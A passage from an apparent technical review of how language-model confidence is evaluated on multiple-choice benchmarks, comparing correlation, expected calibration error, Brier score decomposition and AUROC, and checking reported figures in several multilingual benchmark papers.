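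Correlation also works for scores that are not probabilities. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) lists common measures including entropy, length-normalised likelihood and percentages that a model states in words. Only the last is on a scale that can be compared directly with how often the model is right. With entropy confidence, an evaluator can still check whether answers at 0.32 are right less often than answers at 0.79. For such measures, the paper proposes "rank-calibration", a standard based on order.

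The square of the Pearson correlation is the share of the variation in soft accuracy that the best linear function of confidence accounts for. This share is 56% at a correlation of 0.75 and 16% at 0.40. The correlation therefore measures how well a user could predict soft accuracy from the confidence score after rescaling it.

Fixing the scale of a model's confidence is often easy. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested a Qwen model and Jais, a bilingual Arabic and English model, on medical questions. Adjusting the temperature removed most of the calibration error. For Jais, however, the rescaled confidence was close to the model's overall accuracy on almost every question. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 58% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. So although Jais's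 calibration error was small, its confidence was nearly useless for choosing which answers to check. A fair argument for the correlation is that it would expose this weakness, because a score that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones cannot correlate strongly with correctness.

The algebra supports half of the inference from correlation to calibration. If a model's top probability is perfectly calibrated, its covariance with correctness (scored 1 or 0) equals its variance, so the correlation equals the standard deviation of the top probability divided by the standard deviation of correctness. For example, a model that gives 0.90 on half the questions and 0.50 on the other half, and is right at those rates, has an accuracy of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.20 / 0.46 = 0.44. A calibrated model whose confidence varies must therefore have a positive correlation, and a zero or negative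 one is evidence against calibration if there is enough data to rule out chance.

*Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) argues in this safer direction, taking correlations of −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English between models' reported confidence and their accuracy as a sign of "general miscalibration". Most users of the correlation also want a high value to show good calibration. That does not follow mathematically, because a correlation does not depend on the overall level of the confidence scores.

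### The Persian study

Heydari Rad and colleagues treat the correlation as evidence of good calibration. They generated 10,289 general-knowledge questions from Persian Wikipedia by training a language model to write questions for passages with known short answers. Other models proposed wrong options, either by filling the blank left when the answer was removed from a full sentence or by finding words with similar meanings. The researchers discarded candidates of the wrong grammatical or semantic type, ranked the rest by similarity to the right answer, and kept the top three. Two native speakers checked 200 questions and judged 97.5% of them valid and 94.5% of the wrong options plausible enough to mislead.

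The researchers then used the lm-eval software to score six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ran each model at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision (the number of bits that store each parameter). The table gives the 16-bit results, all multiplied by 100. The last column gives the Pearson correlation across questions between entropy confidence and soft accuracy.

| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation |
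|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 40.1 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| Dorna2 (based on Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9 | 39.2 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Maral-7B | 31.1 | 27.2 | 95.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.2 | 48.8 | 25.3 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.2 | 42.5 | 30.5 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.5 | 28.4 | 72.2 | 22.4 |

Heydari Rad and colleagues conclude that Llama and Dorna2 "provided the most reliable confidence estimates", because their certainty aligned most closely with correctness. They describe Maral as overconfident, given its low accuracy, and Qwen2.5-14B as more conservative.

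The correlations are stable. With more than 10,000 questions, the random error in each is only about one point, and switching to 8-bit precision changed none of them by more than 1.5 points. They also provide information that accuracy alone does not, since Qwen2.5-14B is the most accurate model but has only the fourth-highest correlation. A linear fit on confidence would account for 56% of the variation in Llama's soft accuracy, compared with 17% for Qwen2.5-14B and 5% for Mistral.

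Llama's high correlation could reflect a real ability to recognise hard questions. Its soft accuracy was 52.5% on "where" questions, but only 30.0% on "when" questions and 27.0% on "how many" questions, which is close to guessing. If a model answered confidently about places but spread its probability across the options for dates and quantities, its correlation would be high because its confidence tracked its accuracy. The study does not break confidence down by question type, so whether Llama did this is unknown.

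### Does the confidence column contain confidence?

On a four-option benchmark, hard and soft accuracy can differ by at most 1 minus mean confidence. Maral's reported confidence of 95.9 allows a difference of 4.1 points, and its actual difference is 3.9. The figures are within the limit, but so close to it that they imply very strange behaviour.

A model reaches the limit only if all its wrong answers are certain and each of its right answers is either certain or an even split between two options. To produce a difference of 3.9 points in this way, Maral would need near-ties on almost 8% of the questions, or about 800, and the correct option would have to have the higher probability in practically all of them. Its mean confidence would be at most 0.88 on its right answers and at least 0.99 on its wrong ones. Confidence would fall as soft accuracy rose, so the correlation would be negative,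 at about −0.16 in the simplest case, but the reported correlation is +0.563. If every column comes from the same option probabilities, the confidence and correlation columns for Maral cannot both be right.

The Qwen figures look odd for a different reason. Both models have low reported confidence, but their hard and soft accuracy are nearly equal, as one would expect if each model put most of its probability on a single option. Low confidence could still be consistent with this if errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so it helps to quantify the mismatch.

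Suppose a model gives the same top probability on every question and divides the remainder equally among the other three options. A mean confidence of 0.253 then corresponds to a top probability of about 0.65. With Qwen2.5-14B's hard accuracy of 0.492, soft accuracy would be 0.492 × 0.65 + 0.508 × 0.12 = 0.38, which is 11 points below the reported value. If 0.253 is instead the mean normalised entropy, the top probability is about 0.92 and soft accuracy would be 0.47, which is 2 points below the reported value. The table repeats this calculation for all six models.

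| Model | Reported soft accuracy | Estimate if the column is confidence | Estimate if the column is normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1 | 43.9 | 36.2 |
| Dorna2 | 39.2 | 41.7 | 35.6 |
| Maral-7B | 27.2 | 31.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.8 | 37.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.4 | 29.0 | 27.5 |

These are rough estimates, since real probabilities vary from question to question. For Llama, Dorna2 and Mistral, the reported value lies between the two estimates, so it does not show which one is better. For Maral and the two Qwen models, the entropy estimate is off by 1 to 2 points and the confidence estimate by 4 to 11.

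The most likely explanation is that the column holds mean normalised entropy because someone left out the final subtraction from 1. Evidence from the Arabic and English medical tests, which were not part of this study, supports this. Qwen's confidence was above 0.99 on 68.9% of the English questions, and only 65.6% of those answers were right. If that confidence is the top probability, the model's mean entropy confidence on English was at least 0.63, however many options the questions had. That is much closer to 0.747, the value for Qwen2.5-14B if the Persian column is entropy, than to the printed 0.253. But the medical test used different questions and languages, and possibly a different version of Qwen.

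The correction would reverse much of what Heydari Rad and colleagues say about confidence. Maral, their example of overconfidence, would have a mean confidence of 0.04, with its probability spread almost evenly over the four options. Qwen2.5-14B, their conservative model, would be the most confident of the six. Entropy confidence cannot exceed the top probability on a four-option question, so Qwen's average top probability would be at least 0.75. Since it was right 49% of the time, it would be overconfident by at least 25 percentage points.

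The effect on the correlation column is unknown. If the researchers computed the correlations from 1 minus normalised entropy, as their formula specifies, and left out the subtraction only when averaging, the correlations are unaffected. If they left it out throughout, every sign is wrong, and Llama would be the model with the strongest tendency to be unsure when right. It would be surprising if all six models behaved that way, but that doesn't rule it out. The error could also have another cause, such as mixing length-corrected and uncorrected scores. Checking the raw option probabilities would quickly settle the matter.

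### Right and wrong answers on MMLU

Other researchers use normalised entropy in a similar way. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) computes it from DeepSeek-v3.2's option probabilities and compares its values for right and wrong answers. It describes entropy as a measure of hesitation and uses "confidence in the chosen answer" only for the top probability.

Moore and colleagues offer broader evidence than the Persian study, and their results don't include the column that was a problem there. They tested five Llama and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. For each model and MMLU subject, they computed the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and whether the answer was right. A negative correlation is the good result because they measured uncertainty rather than confidence.

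Moore and colleagues compared nine measures. Choice entropy, the entropy of the rescaled option probabilities, was the most consistent, with mild to moderate negative correlations for nearly all models and subjects. The exceptions were the 1-billion-parameter Llama, whose correlations were low in every subject, and a few subjects in which no model showed any correlation. They attributed these exceptions to weak models and very hard questions. The choice entropy result carries over to entropy confidence, which is calculated by dividing choice entropy by ln 4 and subtracting the result from 1. Because all MMLU questions have four options, the conversion only reverses the order of the questions.

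The other eight measures use the entropy of the whole vocabulary or of the most probable tokens, whether or not those tokens are options. On all of these, the instruction-trained Mistral 7B v0.1 had weak positive correlations, meaning it was right slightly more often when it was more uncertain. Choice entropy did not have this problem, probably because entropy over many tokens also reflects uncertainty about how to begin the reply, such as whether to write a letter or a word.

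However, the researchers checked calibration only for measures that had already matched human disagreement in opinion surveys, and the top probability had not. Their results show that choice entropy is the best of nine kinds of entropy, but do not establish whether it predicts right answers better than the top probability does.

Describing the coefficients as "mild to moderate" may also understate how well the measure works. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, Spearman's correlation between uncertainty and correctness cannot reach 1 unless uncertainty also takes only two values. If every question has a different uncertainty and a model answers a share p of them correctly, the strongest possible correlation is √(3p(1 − p)), reached when every right answer has lower uncertainty than every wrong one. This maximum is 0.87 at 50% accuracy and 0.52 at 90%. A correlation of 0.40 is therefore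 close to the maximum in an easy subject, but less than half of it in a subject where the model is right half the time.

Moore and colleagues added a second test based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. To compute it, they averaged the two distributions, measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average, and took the square root of the mean of the two divergences. The test has four steps:

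1. Divide the questions into those with above-average uncertainty and those with below-average uncertainty.
2. In each half, count how often each letter is the correct answer and how often the model chooses it.
3. Compute the distance between these two distributions in each half, then subtract one distance from the other.
4. Repeat the calculation 1,000 times with questions assigned to the halves at random, to see how large a difference chance would produce.

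With choice entropy, the difference was positive for all ten models, ranging from 0.031 to 0.217, and was very unlikely to be due to chance in every case. Its average size, 0.097, was the largest of the nine measures. Moore and colleagues interpret a positive difference as good calibration. This makes sense if they subtracted the distance for the confident half from the distance for the uncertain half, although they label the halves the other way round in their text.

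The test is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares totals for each letter without checking individual answers. If the correct answers to four questions are A, B, C and D, and the model answers B, C, D and A, the distance and the accuracy are both 0. A positive difference mainly shows that an uncertain model favours particular letters more than a confident one does. This stronger preference probably accompanies more mistakes, but the correlation with correctness measures mistakes directly.

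The paper's abstract reports "moderate to strong evidence of model calibration", but its conclusion describes the calibration as "weak but statistically significant". The weaker description fits the results better. On a benchmark as large as MMLU, even a slight relationship is statistically significant.

### Correlations across school subjects

Several benchmark papers compute a model's mean confidence and accuracy for each subject, then correlate the two across subjects. This approach has some appeal because an individual answer is only right or wrong, while accuracy over a whole subject is a frequency that an evaluator can compare with a probability. The syllabus already divides the questions into groups, and the correlation seems useful to users for judging whether a model's confidence indicates which subjects it does well in.

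Koto, Aisyah and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia*, used this method on IndoMMLU, a set of 14,981 Indonesian exam questions in 64 combinations of subject and school level. They tested mT0-xxl, BLOOMZ and GPT-3.5. For the two open models, they took confidence from the option probabilities. For GPT-3.5, they drew seven answers per question and used the share each option received. All three correlations were above 0.85, and the researchers called the models "well-calibrated". They said such a check gives hints about how far to rely on a model in practice.

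In *ArabicMMLU*, Koto, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on 14,575 Arabic exam questions in 40 tasks. BLOOMZ, AceGPT-chat and Jais-chat had correlations above 0.9, and the researchers again described them as well calibrated. The three models' overall accuracies ranged from 47.8% to 62.3%.

These correlations may not involve confidence at all. The Arabic study says that it compared "the probability of the correct answers" with accuracy. Taken literally, that probability is soft accuracy, which an evaluator can compute only with the answer key. The reported correlation would then be between soft and hard accuracy across tasks, which will be high for almost any model because both fall on harder tasks. But the plot's caption mentions only average probability scores, which could equally mean the top probability.

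The Indonesian study defines confidence as the predicted likelihood that the chosen answer is correct, but the average standard deviation it reports, 43.9 percentage points, is hard to reconcile with that definition. With seven answers and at most five options, the most frequent option must appear at least twice, so GPT-3.5's confidence in its chosen answer must lie between 0.29 and 1, and the standard deviation cannot exceed 36 percentage points. The share of samples that chose the correct option can range from 0 to 1 and could produce the reported figure, so this study too may have plotted soft accuracy.

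In the most recent example, *GreekMMLU*, Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) evaluated models on 16,857 public questions in Greek covering 45 subjects, with five worked examples in each prompt. They found a correlation of 0.93 for Llama-Krikri-8B, a model adapted to Greek, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.13 for the older Llama-2-7B. They concluded that reliable calibration comes mainly from training on the language.

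An appendix gives different correlations (0.96, 0.87 and 0.46) for the same three models and the same number of examples. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The models rank in the same order in both places, but the gap between Krikri and Qwen shrinks from 0.19 to 0.09.

The appendix also undermines the conclusion about language. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, neither of which is adapted to Greek, have correlations of 0.95, almost the same as Krikri's. Llama-2-7B's correlation may be low more because of its lack of knowledge than because of its confidence. It answered 35.0% of the questions correctly, against 30.4% for random guessing, so there was little real variation in accuracy between subjects for its confidence to correlate with.

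## The case for comparing stated probabilities with how often the model is right

If a model gives an answer a probability of 80%, a user needs to know whether about four out of five such answers will be right. A correlation can't show this, because it stays the same if every score rises or falls by the same amount. Researchers who measure calibration in its original sense therefore collect the answers with a probability near 80% and count how many are right.

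A model's stated probabilities should match how often it is right because users weigh them against costs when deciding which answers to check. If a missed error costs ten times as much as checking an answer, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%, so the user should check answers with a confidence below 0.90 and accept the rest. Another user, for whom a missed error costs only twice as much as a check, can use the same probabilities with a cut-off of 0.50. If a score only ranks the answers, neither user can choose a cut-off without first finding out how often answers at each score are right.

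*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example of how misleading stated probabilities can be. On practice material for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its answers at a similar probability. A user who trusted the 0.96 would expect 4 errors in 100 answers, but would get 7 from GPT-4 and 45 from GPT-3.5.

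### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose a model answers ten questions. On five of them its top probability is 0.90, and on the other five it is 0.50.

| Top probability | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The model is underconfident where points lie above the diagonal, as in the first row, and overconfident where they lie below it, as in the second.

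Real probabilities rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators sort answers into bins, which are groups with similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. The correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.65. If the model halved its confidence on every question, to 0.45 and 0.25, the correlation would still be 0.65, but ECE would rise to 0.35.

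ECE also depends on which probabilities the evaluator includes. Some evaluators use only the probability of the model's chosen option, while others use the probability of every option and count an option as right if it is the correct answer. Suppose a model always gives its first choice 0.97 and the other three options 0.01 each, but the first choice is correct 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. ECE is 0.27 for the chosen options alone and 0.135 for all the options, so two papers using different methods can report values that differ by a factor of two for the same model.

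### The Brier score and its three parts

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that the evaluation of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score named after him is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

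The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over the chosen answers, where p is the probability given to the answer and o is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the ten-answer example, each right answer at 0.90 contributes 0.01, and each answer at 0.50 contributes 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. The total is 1.30, so the Brier score is 0.13. Another version sums the squared errors over all the options of a question, and that version is equivalent to the corrected linear score.

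In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (n_b / N) × (p_b − a_b)²
- resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (a_b − a)²
- uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

Here p_b is the stated probability in group b, a_b is the accuracy in that group and a is the overall accuracy. The reliability term is a penalty despite its name, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the groups differ more in accuracy. Uncertainty is the Brier score of a forecaster who states a as the probability for every question.

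The split follows from the mean squared error within each group, which is (p_b − a_b)² + a_b(1 − a_b). The first term is the calibration gap. The second remains even if the stated probability matches the group's accuracy, because some answers in the group are right and others are wrong. Averaged over all the groups, the second term equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of accuracy between groups, which is uncertainty minus resolution. The split is exact if all the answers in a group have the same stated probability, but bins that span a range of probabilities leave a small remainder.

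The table applies this to the same ten answers with three sets of stated probabilities. Uncertainty is 0.21 in each case.

| Stated probabilities | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.50, as before | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1.00 and 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 on every question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. An evaluator can move from the first row to the second by looking up how often past answers at each confidence level were right. Moving from the third row to the second requires new information about which questions the model will get wrong.

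### Calibration before and after post-training

Early tests on lettered options gave encouraging results. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. The benchmarks included MMLU, TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions, and the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-bench, a large and varied collection. The researchers calculated ECE by sorting the top probabilities into ten bins of equal size.

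The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA and on a logic benchmark that was difficult for them. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Across the BIG-bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable relationship between accuracy and calibration, which supports measuring the two separately.

These results depended on the question format. The models had to see the options, because otherwise the probability of a right answer is split among its possible wordings. When the researchers replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration became much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. It could compare concrete options but didn't reliably recognise when all of them were wrong. It did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false,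 although it was overconfident near the extremes.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its two reliability diagrams cover the same subset of MMLU and include the probabilities of all four answer letters. The pre-trained model was "highly calibrated", but post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

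A likely reason is the difference in training goals. Pre-training uses the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so the model does best by giving the true probabilities of the next token. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to produce responses that people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues note that this tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward. In their own post-trained models, raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three benchmarks. At that temperature, a top probability of 0.97, with the rest shared equally among three other options, drops to 0.68, but the chosen answer stays the same.

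*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this explanation on three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with proper scores, were better calibrated than a third version, which was trained further to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs. This further training does not use a proper score. The study measured calibration on the meaning of generated answers instead of option letters, so it supports the explanation but does not repeat the GPT-4 test.

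The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the format from that of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. The position paper also attributes overconfidence to incentives, since most benchmarks give "I don't know" and a wrong answer the same score of zero, so guessing scores better than abstaining.

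### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Karmakar and Chatterjee, whose audit showed how much ECE depends on rescaling, also compared option probabilities with the model's stated confidence. After each answer, they asked the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The table gives their results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They used 500 questions per prompt and ten bins of equal width, and averaged the results over the two or three prompts for which at least 80% of the replies contained a usable number.

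| Model | Accuracy | ECE, option probabilities | ECE, confidence in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |

The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The confidence each model stated in words exceeded its accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points on average, and the models were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On the four easier benchmarks in the audit, neither kind of confidence was consistently better.

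The audit also found that ECE can be misleading when the evaluator marks correct answers wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee's scoring rule accepted an answer only if the output, or its last line, began with the correct letter. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, the five models scored 10% to 20%, less than they would have by guessing. A rule that searched the same outputs for the chosen letter gave 47% to 71%. Calculating ECE with the first rule would make a model look overconfident because of scoring errors.

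Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, compared calibration across languages. They tested models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from eight families on human-translated MMLU questions in 15 languages. Each prompt included eight worked examples. The table shows ECE for the top probability.

| Model | English | Average of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 |
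| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 |
| Phi | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.342 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 |

All the models except Olmo3 were better calibrated in English. The gap was smaller for Qwen3, whose training data covers 119 languages, than for Qwen2.5, whose data covers 29. A model's calibration in one language may therefore be a poor predictor of its calibration in another.

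The LLaMA3 figures need caution because some of them conflict under Murphy's split. In Chinese, the reported ECE is 0.419, so the reliability term must be at least 0.419², or about 0.18, since the average of squared gaps cannot be less than the square of the average gap. The model's accuracy of 23.1% makes the uncertainty term another 0.18. The Brier score should therefore be around 0.35 unless confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. It did not, since a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 51% of the time. Yet the reported Brier score is 0.196. Arabic has a similar discrepancy, while the English figures are consistent. The ECE and Brier figures for Chinese and Arabic therefore probably come from different sets of probabilities. The advantage of English still appears in the other models.

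Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the probabilities afterwards. Using a single temperature for all languages reduced Aya's average ECE from 0.244 to 0.154 but raised LLaMA3's from 0.224 to 0.234. Aya was overconfident in every language, whereas LLaMA3's errors varied by language, so one adjustment could not fix them all. Reliability may be correctable, but the correction has to be fitted on questions like those the model will face.

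Kissling and colleagues tested factual knowledge on 7,731 facts and found that the calibration error of the top probability generally fell as models within a family grew. For Qwen3.5, it fell from 0.247 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.114 at 9 billion. Using five wordings of each fact reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's error further, to 0.034. The confidence score was the sum of the top probabilities from the wordings that led to the selected answer, divided by five, so disagreement between wordings lowered it. The largest models in this test and in the Anthropic one had the lowest errors, but in the multilingual test, errors differed widely between models of similar size.

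### Putting entropy confidence into the ECE formula

The ECE formula subtracts confidence from accuracy, which makes sense only if confidence is on a probability scale, and entropy confidence isn't. The calibrated model that always gives 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 has an entropy confidence of 0.32 and an accuracy of 0.70, so the formula gives an error of 0.38 instead of 0. If another model gave the same probabilities but was right only 32% of the time, the formula would give an error of 0, although the model's top probability would be 0.38 too high.

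On four-option questions, entropy confidence cannot exceed the top probability, so a mean entropy confidence above accuracy still shows overconfidence. A mean below accuracy is compatible with overconfidence, underconfidence or good calibration. Heydari Rad and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-14B therefore would not show that the model was cautious, even if the confidence column were correct.

In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) apply the ECE formula to the score 1/(1 + H), where H is the average entropy of the tokens a model generates while solving a problem. They acknowledge that this score is a surrogate, "not a true posterior probability of correctness", and say the result measures how far low entropy coincides with right answers. They also warn that the scores are not comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

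Even the unit of entropy affects ECE, although it doesn't change the ranking of the answers. An entropy of 0.25 in natural logarithms gives a confidence of 0.80, while the same entropy in bits is 0.36, which gives a confidence of 0.73.

The surrogate ECE averaged 0.215 on MMLU across five models and was only 0.058 for Qwen3-8B. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the average was 0.632, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.899. Zhao and colleagues conclude that calibration gets worse as tasks get harder, but their results may largely reflect accuracy. If a model's entropy per token is low on almost every question, its score is almost always close to 1, so the gap between the score and accuracy is close to the error rate. Llama's 0.899 fits this pattern, since a gap that large requires a high average score and an accuracy of about 10% or less.

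An evaluator can convert entropy confidence into a probability by recording how often answers at each confidence level are right on one set of questions, then using those rates as the stated probabilities on another set. ECE is meaningful for the converted scores.

### How much ECE depends on the bins

Critics object that ECE depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. In the ten-answer example, two bins give an ECE of 0.10. A single bin gives 0, because the errors in the two bins cancel out and mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70. Ten bins with one answer each give 0.30, because the accuracy in each bin is either 0 or 1 and never matches a probability of 0.90 or 0.50.

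Both problems occur in real data. With bins of equal width, nearly all of a very confident model's answers can fall into the top bin, where opposite errors cancel out. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this crowding, and Kissling and colleagues chose them so that the bins would follow the distribution of the scores. Small bins make chance variation look like miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated model's answers to 500 questions are split into ten bins of 50, each with a true accuracy of 70%, its expected ECE is about 0.05. Llama-3.2-3B's ECE of 0.085 in the audit could therefore be partly noise.

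The objection matters most when differences are small. Whatever the bins, ECE cannot be lower than the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy, so no choice of bins could hide the 60 points by which the confidence that models stated in words exceeded their accuracy. Evaluators can also report the Brier score, which needs no bins, and publish the reliability diagram to show where confidence and accuracy differ.

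### Low ECE without useful confidence

A more serious objection is that a model can get an ECE of 0 by stating its average accuracy on every question. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to carry any information. Jais came close to this on medical questions, where its adjusted confidence was almost constant. In the multilingual test, LLaMA3 had its second-lowest ECE, 0.082, in Yoruba, where it answered only 27.4% of the four-option questions correctly. Its Brier score there was 0.194, barely better than the 0.199 it would have got by stating 0.274 every time.

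The way an evaluator calculates the probabilities can produce the same effect. Kissling and colleagues found that averaging log-likelihoods over all the tokens of a statement, instead of adding them, improved calibration but lowered accuracy. The averaging flattened the probabilities so much that OPT-1.3B's confidence never exceeded 0.50, and low confidence on every question looks like good calibration when a model is usually wrong.

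Defenders of the standard can accept this objection, because they need calibration to make the probabilities usable and can require resolution as well. The Brier score combines the two, and its uncertainty term, which is the score from always stating the model's overall accuracy, is a fair baseline. Kissling and colleagues instead compare Brier scores with 0.25, the result of always stating 0.50, which makes OPT-125M's 0.241 slightly better than an uninformative score. That model was right only 15.6% of the time, so always stating 0.156 would have scored 0.132. Llama-3.1-8B, with an accuracy of 62.2%, scored 0.130 against a baseline of 0.235, so its probabilities helped to predict which answers were right.

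## The case for judging confidence by how well it separates right from wrong answers

People who judge confidence by discrimination argue that most practical uses depend only on how the scores rank the answers. For example, if a hospital wants doctors to check the fifth of a model's answers that are most likely to be wrong, halving every confidence score would send them the same answers. Ranking is also all that matters in selective answering, where a system gives the model's more confident answers and either withholds the rest or passes those questions to a human. If the scale is wrong, a few questions with known answers are enough to correct it, but no change of scale can make a score that ranks answers badly rank them well.

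### AUROC and the curve of accuracy against answers given

Suppose a model answers six questions. Its four right answers have confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and its two wrong answers have 0.85 and 0.55. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in six of them. AUROC is therefore 6/8 = 0.75.

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of right answers above each possible confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The formula for the area under this curve (AUROC) in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) counts a tie in confidence between a right and a wrong answer as half a success, so a model with the same confidence on every question gets 0.5, the same as a random ranking.

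A second curve shows what a user gains by declining the least confident answers. The table gives its points for the same six questions.

| Questions answered | Lowest score accepted | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.55 | 4 | 67% |

AUROC averages over the whole curve, so two models with the same AUROC can make different numbers of mistakes on their most confident answers. For example, two models might each get 90 of 100 questions right. The first gives two of its wrong answers the highest scores and the other eight the lowest. The second scores all ten of its wrong answers below 72 of the right answers and above the other 18. Both have an AUROC of 0.80, but if each answers only its most confident 50 questions, the first makes two mistakes and the second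 makes none. A user who needs very few errors should therefore look at the high-threshold end of the curve as well as at AUROC.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that two summaries of selective answering depend only on how the scores order the answers. Squaring every score or dividing it by ten changes neither summary, so the paper concludes that they measure discrimination rather than calibration.

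### Repairing the scale afterwards

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates three tasks that are easy to confuse: finding an informative score, converting it into a probability, and choosing a cut-off. Temperature scaling is a simple way to convert the score. The evaluator tries different temperatures on labelled questions, keeps the one with the best average logarithmic score, and applies it to new questions.

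If a model always gives its top choice a probability of 0.97 and the other three options 0.01 each, but is right only 70% of the time, the best temperature is 2.35. This lowers the top probability to 0.70 and raises each of the others to 0.10.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the chosen answers, but with more than two options it can change how questions rank by top probability. For example, one question might have option probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and almost nothing on the other two, while another has 0.76, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. The second has the higher top probability, but at a temperature of 2 the top probabilities become 0.60 for the first and 0.51 for the second, which reverses their order. AUROC can therefore shift a little after temperature scaling. Platt scaling, which fits a rising S-shaped curve from top probability to the chance of being right, preserves the order exactly.

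*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) applied a fitted curve of this kind to scores for computer-written database queries. The raw scores were overconfident, but after the correction the best combined score had an expected calibration error of 0.031. In a separate test of selective answering, the study chose cut-offs on half the questions and checked them on the other half. With a target error rate of 30%, the system answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong.

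### Fifteen chat models

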